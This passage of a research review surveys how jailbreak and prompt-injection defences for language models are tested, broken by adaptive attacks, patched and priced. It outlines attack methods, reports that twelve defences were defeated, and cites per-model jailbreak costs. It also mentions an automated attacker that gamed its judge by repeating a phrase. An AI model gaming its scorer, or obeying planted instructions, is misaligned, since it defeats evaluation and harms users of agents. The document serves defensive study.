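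Outside Go, the evidence is mixed. *NetGuise* (2026) describes a program that disguises network traffic from a censor's classifier. When the censor retrained the classifier on the disguised traffic, a retrained attacker found new ways to evade it. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) reports more encouraging results. It trained an attacking and a defending language model together, then reran established jailbreak methods against the defender. On one model, the success rates of two black-box methods fell from 45.0% to 7.2% and from 48.8% to 10.0%, while a gradient-based method still succeeded 25.3% of the time, down from 61.6%.

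### Continual adaptive robustness

If new attacks keep appearing, one way to judge a defence is by how fast it recovers. Dai and colleagues call this ability *adversarial resilience* in their 2024 position paper. In the full version of the problem, the defender sees only the attacked inputs that arrive during use, without their correct labels or the unaltered originals. An attacker could also plant misleading inputs to corrupt the defender's update.

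*Continual adaptive robustness* is a simpler version in which the defender learns the whole recipe for each attack, for instance from a published paper or its own security team. The defender can then generate attacked training images with known labels. Let K(t) be the set of attacks the defender knows at time t, and L the share of test images on which at least one of them succeeds. The defence must satisfy:

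L ≤ δ_unknown, if a new attack has appeared within the last Δt

L ≤ δ_known, at all other times

Here δ_known is the stricter limit and Δt is the time allowed for recovery. Suppose the limits are 40% and 70%, and Δt is a week. When someone publishes a new attack on 1 March, the model may fail on up to 70% of images until 8 March and up to 40% after that. A further limit applies to errors on unaltered images. The position paper also applies the looser limit to attacks that only the attacker knows, but a later definition, which Dai and colleagues used in experiments, measures Δt from when the defender discovers the attack, so a year of secret use would not count against the defence.

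In those experiments, published in 2025, Dai and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network against L2 changes, then introduced a warping attack, L∞ changes and a recolouring attack, in that order. After introducing each attack, they trained the existing network briefly to update it. Training only on the newest attack made the network lose robustness to older ones, so they also tried sampling from all known attacks, with more weight on the most damaging ones.

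They combined these methods with a penalty on how far an attack can move the network's raw scores from their values on the original image. Call the largest such distance d₁ for one attack and d₂ for another. Dai and colleagues proved that the difference between the average losses under the two attacks is at most

M × average(d₁ + d₂) + D

where M limits how fast the loss can change with the scores and D allows for the finite sample of images. Reducing either distance lowers this limit, so the penalty should help with both old and new attacks.

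| Training at each update | Warping: when learned | After L∞ | After recolouring | Worst of all four | Last update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest attack only | 54.5% | 11.2% | 3.9% | 2.5% | 3.1 hours |
| Newest attack only, with penalty | 61.5% | 47.3% | 25.8% | 19.2% | 4.2 hours |
| Sample of known attacks | 54.3% | 48.1% | 44.8% | 29.4% | 2.3 hours |
| Sample of known attacks, with penalty | 65.1% | 61.6% | 58.5% | 34.9% | 3.4 hours |

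The three middle columns show accuracy against the warping attack over successive updates. When training included neither the penalty nor any older attacks, accuracy fell almost to the 2.1% the network had scored before it trained on warping. *Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training* (2025) still lists such forgetting among the main obstacles to lasting robustness.

Retraining from scratch on all four attacks took between 13 and 61 hours, depending on the method, while each update in the bottom row took about three. The slowest retraining method reached 37.4% accuracy against the worst of the four attacks, slightly above the 34.9% from updating, and the other two reached about 30%. On the other two datasets, however, retraining gave better results than updating. The penalty also doubled the initial training time, to 17 hours. Updating is therefore useful mainly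 because the patch is ready sooner.

These experiments leave out the hardest part of the Go problem, which is that the new adversaries trained against the patched program itself. The researchers fixed the order of attacks in advance, so the next kind of attack did not depend on how the defender had patched the last one.

### When a quick patch is enough

A patch limits the harm from an attack only after somebody notices it. Let r be the number of successful uses per day, h the harm from each, D the days until the defender notices and P the days needed to patch. If the attack works at least once, then

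total harm = h × (the larger of 1 and r × (D + P))

Suppose a new trick gets 10,000 spam messages a day past a filter, each costing its recipient a tenth of a cent. If the defender takes three days to notice and patch it, the total harm is $30, and halving the delay halves the harm. But if a single successful attack does $10 million of damage, even an instant patch comes too late to prevent that loss.

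Training quickly on new attacks therefore helps when each failure does little harm and is easy to notice. Social media filtering, one of the uses Dai and colleagues suggest for resilient defences, fits this description well. Face recognition, another of their suggestions, fits less well because someone who gets into an account once may empty it.

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) make a similar distinction for jailbreaks in *Rapid Response*. They argue that patching is more promising if misuse requires long interaction with the model, or if attackers try a jailbreak on minor requests before using it for dangerous ones. They add that patching may be inadequate if one answer can directly cause great harm.

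"Rapid Response: Mitigating LLM Jailbreaks with a Few Examples" introduces a benchmark, RapidResponseBench, that gives the defender a few examples of each of six jailbreak strategies. In the paper's best method, a language model generates many similar examples, and the defender uses them to retrain a filter that screens users' requests. After one example of each strategy, the attack success rate fell to less than 1/240 of its original level on the same strategies and less than 1/15 on variants the defender had not seen. The filter blocked only slightly more harmless requests than before.

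These results are impressive for such small samples, but the variants were fixed in advance, so nobody had tuned them against the new filter. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know how the response works might design attacks to get around it. They also assume that the developer can recognise a harmful answer after the model gives it, which makes D small. An attack that leaves no visible trace could keep working indefinitely.

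*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research non-profit FAR.AI, sets a deliberately lenient standard for calling robustness solved. The standard allows attackers to temporarily divert most of an AI system's resources, as long as they cause no permanent harm and eventually run out of exploits. Go programs easily meet the first condition because losing a game does no lasting damage, but attackers have shown little sign of running out of exploits.

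If even one successful attack is unacceptable, the defender needs protection that works against attacks it hasn't seen. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for prompt injection, reruns its search for attacks against whatever defence is in place, including a detector trained on its earlier attacks. The strongest defences it tested restrict which sources an AI agent may use for the details of an action, such as the address for an email, instead of trying to recognise malicious text.

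### Measuring the patch and the next attack

Dai and colleagues call for a standard benchmark of continual adaptive robustness that measures how long each update takes, as well as accuracy before and after it. They also recommend testing several orders of attacks, because a single order could favour one method over another.

*Time to patch* should run from the first successful use of an attack until the defence meets its target again, with separate figures for noticing the attack and for building the patch. The measurement should end only when newly trained attacks of the same kind also fail. KataGo's developer had stopped the original adversary within about five months, but the May 2024 program, 17 months after the first patch, still lost to attacks that used rings.

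The defender's resources also need a limit. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), for example, AI coding agents revised attacks on simulated robots and the defences against them over eight generations, with each session limited to 40 minutes for a driving task and 60 minutes for a walking task. In the walking task, the researchers also ran each attack without any defence and excluded those that had no effect, so the defender got no credit for stopping them.

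After every patch or routine update, the tester should rerun all the older attacks, recomputed for the new model, and check ordinary performance. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), the attack success rate was 5.76% against Opus 4.8 and 2.72% against Fable 5, but rose to 8.19% at the next minor release. The success rate of one low-effort method, a single persuasive message, rose from 0.42% to 7.63%.

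A benchmark should measure how much effort an attacker needs to beat the patched model, both from scratch and starting from the last successful attack, since the Go results show that the two can differ widely. It should also report how much effort the patch took. Over the nine rounds of Go training, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them. This ratio is a problem for a defender who wants to find every attack before release, because they must do both, but less so for one who can wait for attackers to reveal their methods.

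The share of time a model is vulnerable depends on how long defenders take to notice and patch each attack and how long attackers then take to find the next one. If noticing and patching take three days and attackers then need 30 days to find another way in, the model is vulnerable for three days in every 33. If attackers need only one day, it is vulnerable for three days in every four.

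## Do tests of language-model defences repeat the old mistakes?

By 2020, nearly every new defence for image classifiers came with some form of adaptive test. Researchers who moved on to language models often went back to a *static test set*, a fixed list of attacks written before the defence existed. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) judged that adaptive testing was in a worse state for language models than it had been for image classifiers a decade earlier. They broke twelve defences, most with reported attack success rates close to zero.

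Some of these defences aimed to stop jailbreaks and others prompt injections. A model can defeat a jailbreak by refusing the user's request. With a prompt injection, the user's request is legitimate, and the model has to read the material containing the attacker's text to carry it out. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *PIPETTE* that a model can block such an attack by halting, but this leaves the user's task unfinished. A test of an injection defence therefore has to report both how many attacks succeed and how many ordinary tasks the model completes.

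### Searching over words

An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter but can't adjust a word by a tiny amount, because language models read text as discrete *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible strings of 20 tokens, too many to try them all. A gradient can point towards a better string, but following it usually leads to a point that matches no real token. The attack then has to switch to a nearby token, and even a small change of wording can alter the model's behaviour unpredictably.

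The best-known gradient attack on text, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), makes 512 queries in each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in total, to tune 20 tokens. A fairly thorough PGD attack on a small image takes 20 steps. Gradient methods are even harder to use against *agents*, language models that operate tools such as email or a web browser, because the gradient doesn't pass through the tools.

Automated attacks on image models need little compute and find errors far better than any person could. Nasr and colleagues describe the existing automated attacks on language models as slow and needing a lot of compute, and say that human experts routinely do better. So a failed automated attack is weak evidence that a language model is robust.

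### Twelve defences under attack

Nasr and colleagues used four types of attack. Each one generates inputs, scores the results, uses the most promising inputs to generate better ones, and repeats.

- The gradient attack was GCG, which they ran against only one defence.
- The reinforcement-learning attack trains a language model to write attacks, rewarding it when an attempt comes closer to the goal.
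- The search attack asks Gemini 2.5 Pro to rewrite earlier attempts, while another model grades their progress from 1 to 10. It can query the target up to 800 times.
- More than 500 people took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

The researchers gave the attackers ample computing power because they wanted to know whether an attack could break each defence, however much computation it needed. The table shows the highest success rates they highlight for automated attacks.

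| Defence | How it works | Aimed at | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text with special symbols | Injections | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Injections | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised safety instruction | Jailbreaks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | Jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | Injections | 100% |
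| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | Injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter out suspicious text | Injections | 90% or more |
| PIGuard | Filters out suspicious text | Injections | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks that a model can still repeat a secret word after reading the text | Injections | Every case |
| MELON | Runs the agent again on a dummy task and flags repeated actions | Injections | 95% |

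Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had attack success rates as low as 1% on static tests, and the reported rate for MetaSecAlign was 2%. MELON relies partly on the attacker not knowing about its dummy task, but the search had a success rate of 76% even without that knowledge, and 95% with it.

The researchers used different benchmarks for different defences, so the table is not a ranking. The results also depend heavily on the underlying model. The next table covers AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks for agents. "Static" is the benchmark's standard attack, and "tasks" is the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed when not under attack.

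| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: static | Search | Tasks | GPT-5 Mini: static | Search | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% | 0% | 47% | 76% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% | 0% | 69% | 75% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% | 0% | 75% | 77% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% | 0% | 49% | 54% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% | 0% | 71% | 66% |

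The static test's attacks had a 0% success rate against GPT-5 Mini with no defence, so any defence added to it would have appeared to work on that test. PIGuard stopped attacks best among the filters, but with Gemini it cut the share of ordinary tasks completed almost in half. That loss matters when judging a filter, because one that blocked everything would stop every attack.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that the prompting defences add no robustness beyond that of the undefended model. Their results roughly support this for Gemini, but Spotlighting lowered the search's success rate against GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%. The real benefit may be smaller, because the search ran only once per scenario and its results vary a lot between runs. The researchers also expect a larger budget to raise the success rate against GPT-5 Mini.

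People and the search program both attacked 29 combinations of task, model and defence. The search program succeeded in 69% of them, while at least one person succeeded in every one. This comparison favours the people, since up to several hundred of them tried each case. Of the three individuals who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the program.

### Why the original tests missed these failures

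Many designers built defences using known attacks, then tested them on similar attacks. Nasr and colleagues compare these defences to the image classifiers that were trained only on weak attacks and failed against stronger ones.

Other designers ran an optimised attack, but took it unchanged from earlier work and gave it a small budget. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) show how much it matters to adapt the attack to the defence. They tested eight injection defences on an agent built on Vicuna-7B and six of the eight on one built on Llama3-8B, both small open models. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against every defence tested on each agent.

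One of these defences, a perplexity filter, rejects text to which a language model assigns low probability, such as the gibberish that GCG tends to produce. On the Vicuna agent, ordinary GCG strings succeeded against this filter in 24% of cases, while an attack that also kept its text plausible succeeded in 76%. Another defence paraphrases incoming text to scramble any tuned string. On the Llama agent, ordinary GCG succeeded against it in 8% of cases, while a version adapted to the paraphrasing succeeded in 54%. Ordinary GCG already optimises its strings, so the increase in both comparisons comes from adapting the attack to the defence.

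Zhan and colleagues gave their attackers white-box access to the agent and the defence, which is more than most real attackers have. They used only 100 test cases, attacked each defence separately and did not measure the effect on ordinary tasks. Their results show that the defences had weaknesses that generic attacks missed, but not how often an outsider would find them.

Unreliable automatic judges are the remaining cause, and they can mislead attackers as well as defenders. The reinforcement-learning program attacking StruQ learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase many times. This exploited a tendency of language models, so the higher score was not evidence about the defence. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all their attacks by hand.

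### A filter that never leaked

In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) seem to have found a defence that survives adaptive attack. Most of them work at Swept AI, which sells AI security testing. They placed three secrets, including a database access code, in a developer's hidden instructions to a chatbot. An attacking program then tried to extract the secrets by chatting with the bot, so the test is closer to a jailbreak than to an injection planted in a document. Gemini 2.5 Pro powered both the attacker and the chatbot.

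The program sent ten messages per round and revised its approach after each round, for more than 20,000 attacks in total. The researchers compared nine configurations: no defence, six single defences and two combinations. In the first 25 rounds, none of the single defences suffered a critical leak. Given more time, the program broke five of the six:

| Defence | Round of first critical leak |
|---|---|
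| Screening the user's messages | 39 |
| Security rules in the hidden instructions | 49 |
| Markers around the user's text | 84 |
| Ranking the developer's instructions above the user's | 247 |
| Security rules at both ends of the instructions | 277 |
| Output filtering | None in 500 rounds |

Output filtering is ordinary application code that blocks any response containing text from the hidden instructions. It allowed no leaks, alone or combined with the other defences. The paper reports 15,000 attacks in total for this stress test but describes six runs of 5,000, which would make 30,000.

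But the filter and the scorer had the same weakness, as a jailbreak filter and a similar judge can. Both looked for exact matches with the secrets or the hidden instructions. If the bot had spelled out a password with spaces between the letters, the attacker would have had it, but the scorer would have recorded no leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both miss encoded and reworded secrets, so the result of zero does not show that no secret got out.

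The combination without an output filter did better than the paper's conclusion implies. It leaked in 23 of 5,000 attacks, and the worst leak scored 0.1. A complete secret scores 0.3, so the scorer never found one in these responses. The researchers did not test whether a longer attack would have broken this combination, or whether it leaked secrets in disguised form.

Even a perfect filter of this kind would solve only a narrow problem. It checks for a short list of forbidden strings, and nobody can write such a list for dangerous advice. It could also miss an agent that sends money to a thief before writing any reply to the user. For passwords, developers can avoid the problem by keeping them out of the model's instructions, as Deep and colleagues also recommend.

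### Newer models and stronger attackers

By autumn 2026, leading models resisted most older attacks. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) write in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that static injection tests had become too easy for models by mid-2025. Attacks people devised in a large public competition now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude.

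The Google DeepMind researchers wanted to know whether injection was solved or the attacks had become too weak. They wrote 100 simulated tasks in which the attacker tries to make the model use an unrelated tool, for example to log a health reading while it is booking a tutoring session. Most of these actions are harmless, so a model can't resist just by recognising danger. Sixteen attacking agents worked in teams, shared notes and had 320 attempts between them. The table shows how often they succeeded within the first 150 attempts.

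| Model under attack | Attacker: Gemini 3.6 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 3.8 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 89% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 30% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 27% | 66% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 0% | 13% |

Given all 320 attempts, the strongest attacker succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon 34% of the time. A tester using one of the weaker attackers would have reported zero, even though the test was adaptive. Kurakin and colleagues switched off Google's external defences, so these figures measure the models alone. Models may also be more willing to take a pointless action than a harmful one, so real attacks could succeed less often.

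The strength of the attacker also matters in judging new defences. He and colleagues noticed that automated attackers used for training tend to find one trick and keep rewording it. They rewarded their attacker for finding different strategies, then trained models on the resulting attacks. A search attack based on the one from Nasr and colleagues succeeded on 92.5% of tasks against the open model GPT-OSS-20B before this training and 10% afterwards. On Qwen3.6-27B, its success rate fell from 70% to 5%.

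These are large improvements, but the attacking model had only 4 billion parameters, and the researchers gave it no instructions about how to beat their defence. The same search succeeded 12.5% of the time against a small version of MetaSecAlign, while Nasr and colleagues reached 96% against a larger version with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the attacker. The two versions use different models, and the small model was hard to attack even without MetaSecAlign, so the attacker doesn't explain the whole gap. Still, because the search rarely beat a defence known to be weak, its results don't establish that the new defence is strong.

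### Filters as one layer of defence

Nasr and colleagues accept that filters have some practical value, because they block unsophisticated attacks and are easy to add. Most people who try to misuse a system won't run an 800-query search. A developer who wants fewer incidents may reasonably install a filter that a determined attacker can get past, provided it doesn't block too much ordinary work.

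Combining defences might also help, but the evidence is limited. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) attacked one of his own detectors and cut its detection rate from 100% to 0%. A combination of his detectors caught all 20 of the inputs that had fooled the first, but he had designed those inputs to fool only that detector. When Nasr and colleagues attacked systems with several filters, their adaptive attacks still got through.

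### Defences built into the system

Some designers have stopped relying on the model to recognise an attack and instead limit what an attack can achieve. The best-known example is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its design. Suppose a user asks an agent to email a report to the address in Monday's meeting notes:

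1. A planning model, which sees only the user's request, writes a short program: open the notes, find the address, send the report.
2. A second model, which has no access to tools, reads the notes and returns the address.
3. Ordinary code runs the program. It keeps track of where each piece of information came from and checks it against a security policy before using any tool.

If someone plants text in the notes that tells the agent to delete the user's files, the agent won't do it, because the program has no step for deleting files. The attacker can't change this with better wording, because the design keeps the planted text away from the model that decides what to do. Training can only make a model less likely to follow such text.

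Like the certificates for image classifiers, the guarantee applies only within its stated scope. Someone who can edit the notes can still replace the address without changing the program, so the security policy has to catch the substitution, perhaps by letting the agent send reports only to addresses the user has approved.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reviews CaMeL and six similar systems. In its designers' tests, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no injection covered by its threat model succeeded. It used nearly three times as many tokens as the undefended agent. When He and colleagues tested CaMeL with much smaller models, the average attack success rates were 1.7% and 1.3%.

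Narisetty and colleagues also describe what such systems leave unprotected. CaMeL doesn't try to stop planted text from producing a misleading summary. Some tasks require the agent to act on what it reads, such as adding a meeting to the calendar if an email asks for one. Systems usually ask the user to approve such actions, but people who receive many requests may start approving them without looking.

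The separation can also fail when several agents work together. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes a case in which two agents correctly treat a planted instruction as untrusted data, but a third agent's planning model reads it directly and sends private information to the attacker. Attackers can also plant false facts instead of instructions. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that this succeeded up to 50% of the time against defences that had held the success rate of planted instructions to 0.7% or less, though CaMeL's strictest mode stopped it completely.

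Narisetty and colleagues warn that most of the evidence for these systems again comes from static tests. They ran a small adaptive test on Progent, which checks each use of a tool against a list of permissions. Progent cut the standard attack's success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack designed to trick the model that writes the permissions succeeded only 2.6% of the time. But this was a single handwritten attack on a weak agent, and the researchers suspect that disguising the planted request also made the agent less likely to follow it. Progent also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45% to 27%. The team works for a security company building tools of this type.

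Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL and similar designs out of their experiments. In most of their scenarios the agent could plan every step before reading any untrusted text, so the attacks would have been certain to fail against these designs. They suggest testing them on tasks where the agent's next step depends on what it reads.

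## How can a benchmark put a price on an attack?

The attackers in Nasr and colleagues' tests had nearly as much computing power as they wanted, so their success rates show which defences can fail but not how much a real attacker would have to spend. Testers can estimate that amount if they record the cost of every attempt as well as its result.

Suppose each attempt costs c and works with probability p, whatever happened in earlier attempts. The attacker then needs 1/p attempts on average, so

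expected attack cost = c / p

If each attempt costs $2 and has a 1% chance of success, the expected cost of a successful attack is $200. The chance that at least one of n attempts works is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance that a single attempt works. That comes to 63% after 100 attempts. An attacker who wants to be 95% sure of success needs to budget for 299 attempts, or about $600.

In *When Success Rates Mislead*, the AI security company Irregular calls this measure "expected cost per success" and estimates it by dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number that worked. Irregular proposed it for tests of how well AI models carry out cyberattacks, but the arithmetic is the same when the model is the target. In one challenge, a model had to exploit a misused encryption scheme. It succeeded in 1.7% of runs and each run cost $3.81, so each success cost about $224. In another, the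 model had to move through a network and exploit a known flaw. It succeeded more often, in 4.16% of runs, but each run cost $40.18, so each success cost about $965.

*TRACE* (2026), a paper on testing models with multi-turn conversations, applies the formula to jailbreaks. It divides the average amount spent per harmful request by the attack's success rate, then divides the result by the same figure for the undefended model. A defence that raises the cost per successful attack from $2 to $50 therefore scores 25.

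The result of this calculation depends on the spending limit per request, but not on the number of requests. Suppose half the requests succeed at once for $1 each and the other half never succeed. If the tester gives up on a request after $10, the average spent is $5.50 and the cost per success is $11. If the tester gives up after $100, the cost per success is $101, even though the model is the same. Neither figure helps an attacker with a particular request, who will pay either $1 or an unknown amount above the limit. A benchmark should therefore report the limit and give separate costs for easy and hard requests.

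The formula also leaves out one-time costs. If an attacker spends F to find a reusable attack and uses it to get N harmful answers, each answer costs F/N + c/p on average. If a universal jailbreak costs $10,000 to find and works 80% of the time at 10 cents a try, the first answer costs just over $10,000, but 10,000 answers cost about $1.13 each.

### What a run of failures proves

When no attempt works, there is no success to divide by, but the tester can still rule out high values of p. The chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest p that is compatible with the failures at 95% confidence:

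p < 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

If 1,000 independent attempts all fail, the chance p that an attempt succeeds is below about 0.3%, so an attacker would need at least 334 attempts on average. At $5 an attempt, the attacker's expected cost is at least $1,670. The tester has spent $5,000, and in general this minimum is about a third of what the tester spends.

Irregular asks testers to state how much they spent before giving up, because a task still unsolved after $10,000 is very different from one abandoned after $2. If the failures were independent, the minimum expected cost of solving the task would be about $3,300 in the first case and 67 cents in the second.

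Failed attempts set no upper limit on the expected cost of an attack, because the true p may be one in a thousand, one in a billion or zero, and the expected cost grows without bound as p shrinks. The minimum also applies only to the average cost across attackers, and some will succeed sooner. If p is 0.3%, about one attacker in four will succeed within the first 100 attempts.

The calculation holds only if future attackers choose their attempts the way the tester did. A thousand failures with a weak method are little evidence that a better one would fail. If the attempts are all rewordings of one idea, they may also amount to far fewer than 1,000 independent tries.

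### The AI Security Leaderboard

In July 2026, FAR.AI published a leaderboard that ranks AI models by what it costs to find a universal jailbreak. To build it, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*) collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mainly from research papers, code repositories and online forums. They adapted most of these techniques, because developers tend to patch attacks that circulate word for word. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500.

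They tested these on requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, explosive and cyber attacks. To save money, they worked in three stages for each model and domain:

1. Try the combination on 8 harmful requests, and drop it unless it works on at least 4.
2. Try the survivors on 24 other requests, and drop any that work on fewer than half.
3. Try the remaining combinations on all 72 requests in the domain. Any that work on at least 75% count as universal jailbreaks.

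The table shows how many combinations were universal in at least one domain.

| Model | Found among 1,000 random combinations | Average cost of each | Found among 500 expert combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | $58 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | $278 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | Over $14,000, if any exist | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | Over $14,000, if any exist | 0 |

Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. The two searches did well in the same domains, so Timm and colleagues think the expert exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently. The prices cover only the random search. A price for the expert's search would have to include the expert's time.

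The full results do not support the claim in FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), that $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain. A jailbreak counted if it was universal in at least one domain, those from the random search tended to work in only one, and neither search found any for Grok 4.5 in biology.

Errors in judging probably made Grok and Gemini look slightly safer than they are. Three automated judges scored each answer, and people checked a sample of 600. The judges wrongly counted 2.3% of unsuccessful attempts as successful and missed 23.6% of successful ones. At those rates, a jailbreak that works on 80% of requests would score about 62% on average and would usually not count as universal. The judges' miss rate for Claude and GPT models is unknown because the sample contained no successful jailbreaks of them.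 Timm and colleagues nevertheless argue that the errors do not affect the comparison between models.

A more important limit is that the researchers left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, which they considered too expensive to run on so many combinations. They accept that these attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's Adam Gleave confirms that the researchers deliberately did not make the test as hard as possible. The leaderboard is therefore a very large static test. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood combinations of known techniques that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not, but the $14,000 minimum does not apply to an adaptive attacker.

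FAR.AI plans to update the leaderboard as developers release new models. The July results predate Gemini 4 and GPT-6.2 Astra. For requests about chemical weapons, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* estimates that a single attempt has a 5.7% chance of getting past the safeguards on Gemini 4 Neon and a 1.4% chance on GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need an average of about 18 attempts on Gemini 4 Neon and 71 on GPT-6.2 Astra. These are attempts per harmful answer, so they can't be compared with the cost of a universal jailbreak.

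### From a count to a price

The figures of $58 and $278 are simply the money spent on random search divided by the number of jailbreaks found. A real attacker may need only one, so Timm and colleagues also modelled someone who stops at the first success. This attacker tries combinations in random order, screens each on 8 requests, and tests those that work on at least half of them on more requests, up to 103 in all. With 103 requests, the attacker can usually distinguish a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works only 75% of the time. The expected cost is

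c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × (1/w) × r

Here c is the average price of an attempt, s is the share of combinations that pass the screen, w is the average chance that a combination passes both tests, and r is a correction for similar jailbreaks.

Suppose an attempt costs 5 cents, 10% of combinations pass the screen, 2% pass both tests, and r is 1.5. Each combination takes an average of 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts, or 87.5 cents. The attacker tries 50 combinations on average, for about $44, and multiplying by r to apply the correction raises this to $66. Without the screen, each combination would cost $5.15 and the corrected total would be about $386.

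| Domain | Grok 4.5, with screen | Grok 4.5, no screen | Gemini 3.1 Pro, with screen | Gemini 3.1 Pro, no screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $719 | $307 | $3,300 |
| Biological | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 | $2,800 |
| Explosives | $164 | $925 | $316 | $1,900 |
| Cyber | $206 | $954 | $581 | $6,200 |

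The estimated price depends heavily on how it is calculated. FAR.AI's announcement uses the simple average and gives $24 for a cyber jailbreak of Grok 4.5, while the estimate from this model is $206.

The correction r depends on how many techniques the successful jailbreaks share. For each pair, Timm and colleagues divide the number of techniques the two have in common by the number that appear in either, ignoring techniques that every combination uses. Ten equally successful jailbreaks with nothing in common count as ten, so r is 1. If the ratio is 0.5 for every pair, the ten count as 100 / (10 + 90 × 0.5) = 1.8 jailbreaks, and r is 5.5. The reasoning is that ten versions of one idea are one weakness, which is harder to find than ten separate ones.

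That reasoning doesn't fit the modeled attacker. If 10 of 1,000 combinations work and the attacker tries them in random order, the first success comes after about 91 tries on average, whether or not the ten resemble each other. Similarity matters more to the defender, who may be able to block ten similar combinations with one patch. The corrected price therefore mixes how hard a jailbreak is to find with how easy it is to fix.

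The minimum of $14,200 is also only a rough guide. It is the same for all four models, with and without the screen. By the formula, it should depend on each model's prices, and a failed combination should cost far less when the attacker drops it after 8 requests than after running all 103.

When Timm and colleagues varied the settings to test their conclusions, the order of the models never changed, but the prices did. The median cost across domains for Grok 4.5 ranged from $120 to $925, depending on how the attacker screened combinations. Oddly, requiring a jailbreak to work on a larger share of requests lowered the estimated cost, partly because a stricter standard takes fewer requests to confirm. All the prices are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what a particular criminal would pay.

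### Risk-compute curves

Dollar prices also go out of date. Irregular points out that a task costing $500 today might cost $50 in a year, and suggests reporting the number of tokens as well. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) instead counts floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic calculations a computer performs to run a model. A model with N parameters uses about 2 × N FLOPs per token, so a 7-billion-parameter model uses about 4.2 trillion FLOPs (4.2 TFLOPs) to process 300 tokens. The count also includes the FLOPs used by any model that writes the attacks and by the model that judges the answers.

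A *risk-compute curve* plots the share of harmful requests on which the attack has succeeded against the average computation spent per request so far. Two defences can have the same attack success rate after ten attempts even though one failed at the first attempt and the other at the tenth. The curve shows this difference because it rises earlier for the first defence.

Ehghaghi and colleagues ran three attacks on small open models, with up to ten attempts at each of 200 requests. One picks from a set of templates, one has a second model rewrite the request after each failure, and the third is the gradient attack GCG. The table shows how much computation, in TFLOPs, each attack needed to succeed on half the requests.

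| Model | Templates | Rewriting | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, before safety training | 9.2 | 11.2 | 59.3 |
| Tulu 3 8B, trained on example answers | 52.4 | not reached | not reached |
| Tulu 3 8B, then on preferences between answers | 40.9 | 79.9 | 521.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B, then by reinforcement learning | 25.7 | 72.4 | 503.6 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 8.2 | 15.5 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 22.8 | 38.9 | 399.7 |
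| Qwen3 4B | 21.2 | 31.3 | not reached |
| Qwen3 4B, with extra safety training | 24.5 | 44.8 | 189.0 |

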